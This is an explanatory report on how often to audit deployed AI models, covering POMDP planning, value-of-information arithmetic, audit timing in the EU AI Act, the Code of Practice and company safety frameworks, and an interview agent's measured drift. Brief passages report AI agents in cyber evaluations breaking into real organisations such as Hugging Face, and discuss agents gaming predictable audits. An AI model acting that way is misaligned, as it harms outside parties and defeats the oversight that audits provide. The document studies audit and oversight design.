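# Scheduling audits of deployed AI models over multiple future steps

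## The decision: when to pay for the next audit

An audit of a deployed AI model is a deliberate check that gives evidence about the model's current state. It may be an evaluation on test cases, a human review of real outputs, or an inspection of the system around the model. Companies, regulators and outside researchers audit models because behaviour after release can differ from behaviour in testing. Each audit costs money, and its result becomes less useful as the model and its users change, so whoever pays must repeatedly decide whether to audit now or wait. Engineers who inspect ageing structures and doctors who order tests face the same decision, and much of the theory comes from their fields.

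A thorough check before release is not enough. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that auditors have to watch a system for as long as people use it, because the data it receives shift, users adapt to its outputs, and people find uses that nobody tested. Such change in a model's behaviour or conditions of use between audits is called *drift*, and it can happen without any action by the firm that runs the model. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, a study of an AI agent that conducts job interviews, point out that a vendor can change what it serves without changing the model's name. A visible event, such as a model update or an incident, is a *trigger* if it calls for an audit outside the regular schedule. The *audited party* is the developer, firm or system whose behaviour the auditor examines, and it may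 react to the schedule.

An audit can be expensive and can also put people at risk. Zhang and Esposito write the cost of reviewing a batch of n sessions as c₀ + c₁n, a fixed charge plus a charge per session, so many small audits cost more than a few large ones covering the same number of sessions. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an updated self-driving system, which may need extensive road tests across different traffic and terrain. Those tests also expose other road users to an unproven system. The risk can depend on what the auditor is trying to find out. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, note that a diagnostic test may be riskier for a patient with one illness than for a patient with another. A road test is likewise more dangerous if the car turns out to be faulty.

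### Belief and the value of information

The auditor cannot see directly whether the model has a fault, and instead holds a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states the model might be in. In the simplest case, the model is either sound or faulty, and the belief is the probability of a fault.

Suppose the model has a fault with probability 0.08, and that an audit catches a real fault 90% of the time and raises a false alarm on a sound model 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an audit that reports a fault raises that probability to 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.046), or about 0.61. A clean audit lowers it to 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.874), or about 0.009. If a sound model develops a fault with probability 0.03 in each period, the probability after a clean audit rises to 0.039 after one period without another audit, 0.068 after two, and 0.096 after three, when it is higher than before the audit.

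The general formula does both jobs at once:

b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′, a) · Σₛ Pr(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

b is the old belief, a the action, o the result and s′ a possible present state. The sum adjusts the old belief for drift. The factor before it gives more weight to states that make the observed result likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add to one. The new belief contains everything in the past record that bears on the next decision, as Andriotis, Papakonstantinou and Chatzi (2019) explain for the inspection of ageing structures in *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments*. An auditor who keeps the belief up to date can discard the old results.

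Zhang and Esposito measure reliability on a continuous scale instead of classifying the agent as sound or faulty, but uncertainty still grows between audits and shrinks after each one. Uncertainty about the agent, measured as a variance P, grows by a fixed amount q every week. After s weeks, auditing a batch of n sessions, each scored with noise variance σ², reduces it to 1 / (1/(P + qs) + n/σ²). Larger batches reduce it further, but each added session helps less.

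An audit is worth paying for only if its result can change what somebody does. The *value of information* is the expected fall in loss from deciding after seeing a result rather than before. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton calculate it for a doctor choosing tests in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013, first presented in 1991). If acting on a false alarm loses C and acting on a real fault saves B, one should act when the probability of a fault exceeds C / (C + B). For a model whose owner can withdraw it, with C = 2 and B = 8, the threshold is 0.2. At a belief of 0.08 the owner leaves the model running, but after a failed audit raises the belief to 0.61, the owner withdraws it. The probability that the model is faulty and fails the audit is 0.072, and the probability that it is sound and fails is 0.046. The audit is therefore worth 0.072 × 8 − 0.046 × 2,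 or about 0.48, and the owner should pay up to that. If the false alarm rate were 50%, a failed audit would raise the belief only to 0.135, so the owner would keep the model running whatever the result and the audit would be worth nothing.

Zhang and Esposito prove the corresponding result for a firm that repairs its agent: an evaluation has no gross value if the repair schedule cannot respond to its findings, however large or frequent the batches are. The firm therefore needs to set its audit and repair budgets together.

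### Calendars, greedy rules and plans

A *fixed schedule* sets the audit dates in advance and keeps them whatever earlier audits find. Most calendars in rules and company frameworks are fixed. Zhang and Esposito derive a formula for choosing the interval from the drift rate, the batch cost and the weight of losses. An *adaptive schedule* sets the next date based on the results so far. Krause and Guestrin make the same distinction between choosing a set of observations before seeing any of them and following a conditional plan, in which the next observation depends on the results so far.

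Audit rules also differ in how many future steps they cover. A *greedy rule*, also called a myopic rule, calls for an audit when the benefit in the current step alone exceeds the cost. A *non-myopic plan* also counts how an audit now changes later information, choices and losses.

A greedy rule can use every audit result, complaint and incident on record, and update its belief perfectly, but it takes no account of the future. Heckerman and colleagues describe the standard version: estimate what each available test would be worth if one had to act straight after it, run the best test if it is worth more than it costs, and repeat. They call this procedure "inconsistent with its own assumptions" because it values each test as if it were the last, then allows more. It can therefore stop too early, when no single test is worth its cost but a pair would be.

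Greedy rules can still work well in practice. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which a myopic analysis did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. But Krause and Guestrin note that the greedy choice has no performance guarantee in general. How far it falls short of the optimal choice depends on the problem.

*Learning-Driven Adaptive Audit Scheduling* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of remote data storage audits, criticizes both fixed intervals and simple threshold rules as myopic, but they have different defects. A fixed schedule can't react to new information, even if whoever set it planned years ahead, while a threshold rule reacts immediately but may account only for the near future.

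### The partially observable Markov decision process

In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. If the decision-maker gets only noisy observations of the state, the problem becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. *Provable Distributional Value Iteration under Partial Observability* (2025) traces the idea to Karl Johan Åström, who showed in 1965 that one can treat beliefs about the state as states when planning. The storage problem of Lin and colleagues does not involve AI models, but it is a fully specified audit problem whose parts closely match those of a model audit.

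| Part of the problem | Audit of a deployed model | Audit of a storage node |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Sound or faulty; in richer versions, the type and severity of each fault | Honest or malicious node; number of corrupted blocks; network conditions |
| Actions | Audit or wait | Days to the next audit (1, 3, 5, 7 or 14) and share of blocks to sample (1% to 20%) |
| Observations | Audit result, complaints, incidents | Recent failures, pass rate, response time, reputation |
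| Change of state | Drift, updates, repairs | Corruption spreads between audits |
| Costs | Price of the audit, loss from undetected faults | Transaction fees and computing, with a ceiling on missed corruption |
| Horizon | The months or years the model stays in service | 365 time units |

The aim is a policy, a rule from beliefs to actions, with the lowest expected total cost over the horizon. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, states what such a policy must satisfy:

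Vₜ(b) = minₐ [ c(b, a) + γ · Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) · Vₜ₊₁(b′) ]

Vₜ(b) is the lowest expected cost from period t onwards for an auditor with belief b. For each action a, the auditor adds this period's expected cost, c(b, a), to the expected cost from the next period on, discounted by a factor γ of at most 1. That later cost is an average over the possible results o, each of which leads to its own new belief b′. The auditor then chooses the action with the lower total. No costs remain after the last period, so the calculation starts there and works backwards.

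A greedy rule keeps c(b, a) and drops everything after the plus sign. In *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information*, Andriotis and Papakonstantinou (2020) rewrite the equation to show that the optimal policy also compares benefit with cost. It chooses the inspection whose value minus cost is highest, and skips inspection when none comes out positive. The comparison is therefore sound, but the greedy rule is wrong about what to count as benefit.

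Andriotis and colleagues prove that under the optimal policy, the value of information, before subtracting its price, is never negative. They add that this need not hold under the locally optimal policies that engineers often use. An auditor with a poor rule for responding to results can end up worse off with more results.

### Two periods and one possible fault

A small numerical example shows the greedy mistake. A model has a fault with probability 0.08. The fault costs 10 in each of two periods unless an audit finds and repairs it. An audit costs 1, including the repair, and always finds the fault if there is one. Nobody can locate the fault without an audit. No new faults appear, and later costs are not discounted. Nobody observes the losses as they occur, so the first period gives no information about whether the model has the fault.

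At the start of the first period, the greedy rule skips the audit because the benefit, 0.08 × 10 = 0.8, is less than the price of 1. The belief is unchanged at the start of the second period, so the rule skips the audit again.

| Choice | Expected cost, period 1 | Expected cost, period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never audit (greedy rule) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Audit at once | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Audit in the second period | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

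Working backwards gives the right answer, which is to audit in the first period. If the model is still unaudited in the second period, the best choice is to leave it alone, at an expected cost of 0.8. Waiting in the first period therefore costs 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 in total, while auditing costs 1.0. The audit is worth 1.6, but the greedy rule counted only half of that.

The greedy rule calls for an audit only if the probability of a fault exceeds 0.10, while a two-period plan calls for one immediately if it exceeds 0.05. The two disagree only when the probability is between those figures, but the gap widens as the number of periods grows. Over twelve periods, the greedy rule would still never call for an audit, and the expected loss would be 9.6 to save a payment of 1.

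In this case, planning ahead helps, but adapting the plan along the way does not. No new information arrives that could change the audit date, so a fixed schedule with one audit at the start does exactly as well as the full calculation.

The result reverses if the first loss reveals the fault. The owner can then wait, with an expected loss of 0.8, and pay for an audit and repair only if the loss occurs, which adds 0.08 × 1. The total is 0.88, which is cheaper than auditing at once. The greedy rule follows this plan. It waits, then audits after the loss because a further loss of 10 would exceed the 1 spent on an audit and repair. A cruder form of foresight, which credits the audit with preventing all 1.6 of later losses, audits immediately at a cost of 1.0. Andriotis and colleagues observe that failure in ageing structures is often evident in this way, without an inspection. Whether the same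 is true of an AI model's faults is one of the first things to establish before choosing a schedule.

### Why exact plans are hard to compute

The calculation can be done by hand for one model, one possible fault and two periods, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of periods. In each period, the auditor either waits, gets a clean result or gets a failed one, which makes 3¹² = 531,441 histories over twelve monthly periods and about 6.5 × 10²⁴ over 52 weekly ones.

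Planning on beliefs avoids listing the histories. A belief can take any value in a continuous range, but the equation still has a useful structure. In the example, never auditing costs 20p at a fault probability of p, auditing at once costs 1, and auditing later costs 1 + 10p. Each plan's cost is a straight line in p, and the best cost at any belief is the lowest line there. The same holds for larger problems, with flat surfaces in place of lines; the literature calls them alpha-vectors. However, Andriotis and colleagues explain that at every step of the exact method, the number of alpha-vectors in the new set grows exponentially with the number of possible observations.

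Formal results confirm that the difficulty is partly inherent in the problem. When the state is visible and the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon are each at most K, planning takes on the order of K⁴ steps, according to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026). When the state is hidden, exact planning is PSPACE-hard, and computer scientists expect no efficient general method for such problems. *Provable Distributional Value Iteration under Partial Observability* reports that planning with a hidden state over an infinite discounted horizon is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case.

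These statements describe the worst case, and many audit problems are much easier. If the belief is one number, a laptop can tabulate the best action for each value on a fine grid, for every week of a year. Krause and Guestrin found efficient optimal methods for choosing when to observe a single quantity that changes step by step, but they call the scheduling of several correlated sensors "wildly intractable". Auditing many related models is difficult for the same reason. Twenty models that may each be sound or faulty have 1,048,576 joint states, and if they share a vendor or a base model, the auditor cannot treat them one at a time.

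For medium-sized problems, point-based methods compute the best action only at beliefs the auditor could reach. Andriotis and colleagues report near-optimal results with this approach on problems with thousands of states. For larger problems, researchers train neural networks to choose the action, and generally give up the guarantee of near-optimality. All these methods take the drift rate, the detection rate and the losses as given, so if those numbers are wrong, even an exact solution can do worse than a fixed audit schedule.

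### How an audit reaches past its own period

If an audit today had no effect on later periods, the future term in the Bellman equation would be the same for auditing and waiting, and the greedy rule would be optimal. Planning ahead can beat the greedy rule only when an audit affects later periods, which it can do in four ways: its repairs last, its information carries over, it uses up part of a budget, and it changes the audited party's behaviour.

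The result in the two-period example depends entirely on the repair lasting. An audit's cost falls in one period but its savings are spread over several, so a greedy rule, which counts only the current period's savings, leads to too few audits. This effect is the easiest to allow for, because an auditor who knows roughly how long a fault would otherwise persist can add up the savings without solving a POMDP.

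Information can carry over even when nobody repairs anything. In the earlier belief example, a clean result kept the probability of a fault below its starting value of 0.08 for two further periods, which affects the decisions in both. Waiting can also change how much an audit will reveal. Lin and colleagues simulate a node with 1,000 blocks. When about 5 are corrupt, a sample of 100 catches the problem about 39% of the time; when about 25 are corrupt, the same formula gives 92%. Their learned policy spaces its audits to take advantage of this. Its miss rate is 7.5%, compared with 50% for frequent fixed audits, and its transaction cost is about 83% lower. The comparison somewhat overstates the learned policy's advantage because the miss rate counts failed audits, not how long corruption lasts. An auditor who misses corruption on Monday and catches it on Tuesday has a 50% miss rate, although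 the corruption lasted only a day longer.

A limited budget, by contrast, can make it better to wait. Suppose an auditor can afford one more audit, faults last a single period, and a fault costs 15. The probability of a fault is 0.08 now and will be 0.3 next month, after a planned update. The greedy rule audits today, because an audit is worth 1.2 and costs 1, and leaves no money for next month, when an audit would be worth 4.5. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou handle this by adding the money already spent to the state, so that the plan treats a pound in March differently from a pound in December. They note that this is unnecessary if a fresh allowance arrives at every step. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a proposal for managing long-lived AI agents, gives the auditor a budget per cycle and chooses the checks that provide the most detection for the money. Its formula leaves out later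 cycles, which is harmless only if unspent money cannot be carried over.

The change in the audited party's behaviour is the hardest effect to model. A bridge rusts at the same rate whether or not it has just been inspected, but a developer who knows the audit date can tidy up beforehand and relax afterwards, and one who fears a surprise visit may take more care throughout. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case of a company engineering its product to pass a test. When the chance of a fault depends on the audit schedule, an ordinary POMDP with fixed drift is the wrong model, because the auditor is playing a game against a strategic opponent. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* randomises its checks for this reason. Its claim that "predictable audits are equivalent to no audit for a gaming agent" is about right for faults that the audited party can switch off for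 a day, but too strong as a general rule, since an announced audit can still find faults that the party does not know about or cannot hide.

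## Audit dates in current AI rules and company frameworks

A law or company policy can schedule the next audit in four ways. It can set a calendar date, require an audit after a trigger such as an incident, require one after a measured change in the model's capabilities, or require monitoring tools or evaluators to be in place all the time so that nobody has to pick a date. Most rules and frameworks combine these.

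The EU AI Act requires continuous monitoring of the systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, but sets no audit interval for it. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, with effort proportionate to the risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*, as amended to 27 July 2026). Providers write their own monitoring plans, but the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template, which could include an interval. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the requirements this monitoring must check will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

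American states rely mainly on calendar intervals. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The summary is due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies, according to the law's text as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a compilation by the evaluation organisation METR. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 calls for annual audits, as does the EU's Digital Services Act for very large online platforms.

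### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the AI Act, has a more detailed timetable. The audit dates are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. An encyclopedia entry on the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories.

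Developers must give the Commission's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. The report must be based on a full risk assessment, in which the developer identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and adds safeguards if they are not. The developer may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still holds. The six-month deadline does not apply to a model that is no longer among the developer's most capable, however many people use it.

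Three exemptions further weaken the six-month schedule. The developer can skip the report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, tends to do and has access to) have not changed since the last report. It can also skip the report if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model already judged safe. The first exemption does not take account of how people use the model. If users drift towards riskier tasks while the model stays the same, no report is due at six months, and the developer has to notice the change through its own monitoring.

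The Code's triggers are a material change in the model or its use, a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, and new evidence that the earlier evaluations were inaccurate. The developer also writes some of its own triggers. When it releases a model, it must list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risks would no longer hold, and it must update the report if one of them occurs. This is useful because the developer commits to the list before it has a commercial reason to play down a particular event.

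How soon the audit must follow depends on the trigger. If the developer changes the model, it must finish the full assessment before releasing the change. For every other trigger, the deadline is "a reasonable amount of time". Incident reports to the AI Office have fixed deadlines: two days after the developer learns that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. After any of these incidents, the developer could still have no fixed date for reassessing the model.

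Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests, often automated, at points they choose and justify in advance. They can define these points by time, computing power, number of users or access to new tools. If a light test, monitoring or an incident raises concern, the developer must investigate more broadly or deeply, up to a full assessment.

The Code also requires a yearly review, but of the developer's safety procedures rather than the model. The developer must check whether the procedures are adequate and whether it has followed them, and must do this sooner if it has reason for doubt.

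### What the developers commit to

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic carried out a comprehensive assessment once a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed in full. A model met that standard if its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, had risen fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic explained that it used calendar time for these improvements because it had no metric for their effect. A model that met neither criterion needed no further testing unless the officer responsible for the policy decided otherwise.

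Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 with version 3.0, a complete rewrite around what it calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is triggered by any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold that the company's existing safeguards report does not address. Examples include a new frontier model, a decision to let customers fine-tune an existing one, and a small update that turns out to be far more capable than expected. All of these are changes that OpenAI makes. But OpenAI also says it treats any one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from models. This is a reason to audit an unchanged model again, but the framework's timing provisions set no date for doing so.

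Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model at its first external release. It assesses later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, because it says such changes may undermine the earlier case for accepting the model's risks. The company runs automated benchmarks to detect these changes, for example at the end of a training run. It continues to assess new versions on this basis until it retires the model or releases a more capable one.

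Other developers rely more on fixed intervals. Microsoft runs a quick assessment of each model in scope at least every six months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools, and examines any model with frontier capabilities more closely. Naver, a South Korean technology company, aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or earlier if performance, which it gauges roughly by computing power, has increased sixfold.

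Continuous presence is the newest of the four approaches. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported that month. Embedding lowers the fixed charge in Zhang and Esposito's cost formula. A resident evaluator already has access and knows the systems, so one more check takes little extra work. The evaluator still has to decide what to test each week, which a pledge of presence does not settle.

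### Whether one result can set the next date

The table sorts the main provisions and adds what an earlier result can do to the timing of the next audit.

| Provision | Kind | What brings the next audit | What an earlier result can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Continuous monitoring | The provider's own plan | Whatever the plan provides |
| Code of Practice, regular report | Calendar date | Six months | A finding of no change removes the date |
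| Code of Practice, other updates | Trigger | Incident, change in model or use, new evidence | A worrying light test can lead to a full assessment |
| California SB 53 | Calendar date | Three months, or the developer's schedule | Whatever that schedule provides |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Measured change and calendar | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | A preliminary test decides whether a full one follows |
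| OpenAI, version 2 | Trigger | New or changed deployment | An unexpected gain brings a small update into scope |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Measured change | Meaningful new capabilities | Benchmarks decide whether a risk assessment follows |
| Microsoft | Calendar date | Six months | Frontier-level results lead to a deeper assessment |
| Naver | Calendar and measured change | Three months, or a sixfold gain | A measured gain brings the date forward |
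| Embedded evaluators | Continuous presence | The evaluator's choice | Whatever the evaluator decides |

Several provisions are partly adaptive because they use a simple test to determine whether a more extensive one is needed. But none of them uses the result of a full audit to set the time until the next one, so a model that barely passes gets the same six months as one that passes easily.

Suppose the auditor wants to audit again once the probability of a fault passes 0.08. In the earlier belief example, this takes three periods after a clean audit. After an ambiguous result that left the probability at 0.06, it would take only one, so the same interval would not suit both cases.

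The Code already requires some of the information a better rule would need. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they may give the estimate as a probability distribution. A non-myopic plan would use this forecast to schedule the next audit before a model is likely to exceed that tier. Currently, the forecast goes into the developer's framework document and has no stated effect on any audit date. Article 72 and SB 53 do not prevent a provider from writing an adaptive rule into its own plan or schedule.

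### When capabilities jump

A developer that runs a full audit only after measuring a change in its model saves money when the model improves slowly. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, object that the developer may notice a sudden jump too late. They graded the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, including how clearly each company commits to an evaluation frequency. On that criterion, Anthropic, the only company to specify both a time interval and a change in compute, scored 100%. Naver scored 90%, and seven of the twelve scored 10% or less.

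As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, these grades measure whether a company has made a written commitment, so a company could get full marks for an interval that is far too long. The 100% score is also for a timing rule from the policy that Anthropic replaced two months later.

The objection is sound, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a fourfold rise in capability triggers a full audit, and real danger begins at a tenfold rise. If capability grows smoothly by a factor of four each year, the trigger comes about eight months before the danger, which is ample time for an audit. But if a single update takes the model from three times its starting capability to twelve times, it passes both thresholds at once, with no warning.

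Developers can catch the jumps they cause by testing each update before releasing it. The Code requires this for material changes, and Amazon's framework has a similar rule for major updates. Jumps from outside are harder to plan for. For example, a new way of connecting models to tools could suddenly make an old model more useful to criminals. The developer has no release date to test before, so it depends on monitoring and regular tests. If such a jump is equally likely at any time and a test always detects it, the average delay before detection is three months with tests every six months, and six weeks with tests every three months.

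A capability trigger can also miss a change in risk. Stelling and colleagues point out that safeguards may need updating even if the model's capabilities stay constant, because attackers find new methods. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on monitoring such outside changes.

The Code's main protection against jumps in capability is a safety margin. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must allow for possible capability gains after the assessment and for the chance that the tests understated what the model can do. A wider margin allows more time between audits, so developers should set the margin and the audit schedule together. A developer that audits once a year needs a margin that covers the unexpected gains that could occur in that year.

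### How often internal auditors should look

Most of these provisions concern tests of the model. A company also needs to know whether its access controls, monitoring and approval procedures work. An internal audit unit examines these controls and reports to the company's board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares four frequencies for these audits.

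Annual audits are the professional norm for high-risk areas. Other industries typically audit moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. An annual cycle is predictable and manageable for staff, but AI companies change faster than most. Gomez and colleagues cite estimates that major models appear roughly every 110 days, which means about three releases between annual audits. They also cite fourfold to fivefold annual growth in training compute. At that rate, Anthropic's old fourfold trigger would have taken ten to twelve months to reach on computing power alone, so the six-month limit would usually have come first.

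Audits every three or six months give fresher results but take much more work. A formal audit can last several weeks, and much of the burden falls on the people being audited, who have to give interviews, find documents and report on repairs. In an AI company, these people are often the safety engineers, so too many audits can weaken the work they are meant to protect. Gomez and colleagues would reserve this frequency for the fastest-moving areas and for follow-up after a serious event, such as a safety incident or an unexpected gain in capability. After such an event, the company would confirm over several audit cycles that a repair is holding before making further changes.

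That is a basic adaptive schedule, since a bad result shortens the next few intervals, but it has no rule for when to return to the normal pace.

An ad hoc review responds to a particular event and gives a limited opinion within six to eight weeks. That is quick for an auditor, but it is 40 to 50% of the usual time between major releases. The review also tends to come when the staff involved are busy with the incident.

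Continuous auditing uses software to collect and check evidence all the time. It catches problems early and spares staff repeated requests for records. But it is expensive to build, it gathers large amounts of sensitive data in one place, and someone must also audit the software itself.

The comparison is best on how quickly different findings go out of date. Tests of a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because attackers find new ways around its safeguards. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and findings about who has authority to approve a release last longest. Model tests also cost the most, because they need scarce specialists, while a governance audit consists mostly of interviews and documents. The audits a company needs most often are therefore the most expensive, and a single interval for all audits would waste money on governance or leave the model unchecked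 for too long.

Gomez and colleagues recommend annual audits of stable structures, more frequent audits of selected high-risk areas, and continuous checks where software can do them. This seems right, but they rate decay and cost only as high, medium or low and give no measured rates, so their comparison can be used to rank the areas but not to choose between a three-month and a five-month interval. Zhang and Esposito's formula could give an interval, but it needs a drift rate and a cost, and none of the frameworks above publishes either.

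Gomez and colleagues also distinguish how often a company audits an area from how often it revises the audit plan. Professional standards call for a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a review every quarter. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people used its model but still closely directed the operations. By November, it described a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. Auditors who kept every date in an August plan would still have given too little attention to cyber misuse by November.

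### When the audit itself does harm

All these schedules assume that an audit takes money and time. In the summer of 2026, evaluations also harmed outsiders. METR reported in August that OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic said in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had temporarily halted external cyber evaluations.

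Harm of this kind should be counted in the cost of the audit, and it can reverse the decision. In the earlier two-period example, with a fault probability of 0.08, auditing at once cost 1.0 and never auditing cost 1.6. Suppose that auditing a faulty model also does damage of 10 to others. The expected cost of the audit rises by 0.08 × 10 to 1.8, which is more than 1.6, so it is better not to audit. The break-even fault probability for an immediate audit doubles from 0.05 to 0.10.

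An auditor that leaves damage to outsiders out of its calculation will go ahead anyway, because its own costs have not changed. The firm that commissions the audit, or the firm's regulator, has to include that damage.

Pausing external cyber evaluations also carries risk, because the models can keep changing and uncertainty about them grows during the pause. A long halt may therefore only postpone the danger. Making the test safer can be a better option. In the example, if better isolation adds 0.3 to the cost of the audit and cuts the possible damage from 10 to 1, the expected cost falls to 1.38, and auditing immediately is again better than not auditing at all.

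## An interview agent that drifts: choosing a fixed interval

Zhang and Esposito estimated the drift rate of one deployed agent, a figure that company frameworks leave out. The agent, Zara, conducts live video interviews with job candidates for micro1, a firm that recruits people for AI-training and other remote work. It handled roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week during the study. Between March and August 2026, the firm's trainers watched recordings of 2,611 interviews, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. They scored each interview on nine features, including latency, audio quality and the structure of the conversation. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into an index and measured its changes in standard deviations.

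By the last full batch, on 10 August, the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations. The firm could not have seen this in its raw average scores, which had almost no upward trend.

### Two reviewers and one agent

Reviewer A scored every batch and did nearly all the work alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and took about half of the recordings. On the same batches, B's scores were on average 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's, which is more than the agent's whole improvement. B's arrival therefore lowered the average while the agent was improving. Between 9 May and 10 August, the agent's score rose by 0.48 after adjustment for the reviewers, but the change of reviewers lowered the average by 0.34. Over the whole period, A's scores rose by 0.124 a month, while the raw average rose by 0.002 a month.

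The gap matters for timing because the right interval depends on how much the agent drifts between audits, and a change of reviewer looks like drift. If the agent had not changed in late May, giving half the recordings to B would still have lowered the average by about 0.40. Counting that drop as drift over the 21-week record would roughly double the drift rate that Zhang and Esposito estimate, and the interval formula below would then give an interval about 30% too short. An adaptive schedule could go wrong sooner, because an apparent fall of that size might trigger an extra audit immediately. In the actual record, the change of reviewer instead masked a real change in the agent, so a firm that relied on raw averages could have concluded that the agent hardly drifted and that audits could be less frequent.

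Adding a constant to all of B's scores would not solve the problem, because B was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than A on latency but only 0.13 harsher on conversation structure, and flagged fewer critical failures. The two disagreed most where the form asked for a judgement of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. Zhang and Esposito recommend that two reviewers score some recordings in every batch, and that at least one reviewer work on every batch. They would apply the same rule to AI judges and treat each new version of a judge as a new reviewer.

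### How long a batch stays useful

In Zhang and Esposito's model, reliability next week equals reliability this week, plus the effect of any repair, plus a random change:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + g(eₜ) + ηₜ

θₜ is reliability in week t, g(eₜ) is the effect of repair effort eₜ, and ηₜ is a random change with mean zero and variance q. The model does not assume that an agent gets worse when left alone, only that the firm becomes less sure of its state. For Zara, the random term covers unlogged changes to settings, silent updates by the vendor and a changing mix of candidates. The mix did change: software jobs rose from 17% to 27% of interviews between March and May, and referrals fell from 79% of applicants for April postings to 44% for August postings.

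Zhang and Esposito put the standard deviation of one week's unexplained movement at 0.086, which makes q about 0.0074. Because weekly variances add, the standard deviation of the firm's estimate grows with the square root of time. It reaches 0.18 four weeks after the last batch, 0.25 after eight and 0.30 after twelve. On these figures, if a firm audited 200 recordings every fortnight, the standard deviation would rise from about 0.06 to 0.13 between batches and return to 0.06 after each one.

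The largest change around any software release was 0.20, in April. Uncertainty reaches that size about five weeks after the last batch. The firm's evidence is then stale, in the sense that the firm can no longer tell whether a change that large has occurred. The 95% interval for the five-week estimate is wide, from 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches are too few to estimate a variance precisely.

The estimate also depends heavily on a jump in the index in late May, which nothing in the change log explains. Zhang and Esposito first let the index jump freely at the three software releases, and the drift rate hardly changed. When they also let it jump in late May, the estimated drift fell to zero, although rates up to 0.151 a week remained possible. Because the index had moved in a few steps, at the April release, in late May and around the late-July releases, they advise against reading the five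 weeks as a smooth forecast.

Audit results can also become outdated at different rates for different kinds of failure. Critical failures, mostly faults in matching sound to picture, rose from 2.8% of interviews to a peak of 6.3% in May and fell to 2.5% by August, while the index mostly rose. After a quarter without an audit, the firm could not have known whether the rate was near the top or the bottom of that range.

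### The interval that costs least

Five weeks is not a recommended interval, because it leaves out the cost of an audit and the harm from a wrong estimate, both of which are in the formula for the best interval.

Let a batch cost c, and let the firm run one every h weeks, so that batches cost c/h a week on average. Let κ, the loss weight, be the weekly cost of each unit of variance in the firm's estimate. The derivation neglects sampling error, which means that it treats every batch as an exact measurement. The variance is then zero just after a batch and grows to qh just before the next. Its average is qh/2, which costs κqh/2 a week. The total is

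average weekly cost = c/h + κqh/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/h² + κq/2, equals zero, which gives

h* = √(2c/(κq))

With c = 1,000, κ = 400 and q = 0.05, the best interval is √(2,000/20), or 10 weeks.

| Interval (weeks) | Cost of batches per week | Loss from uncertainty per week | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 50 | 250 |
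| 8 | 125 | 80 | 205 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 13 | 77 | 130 | 207 |
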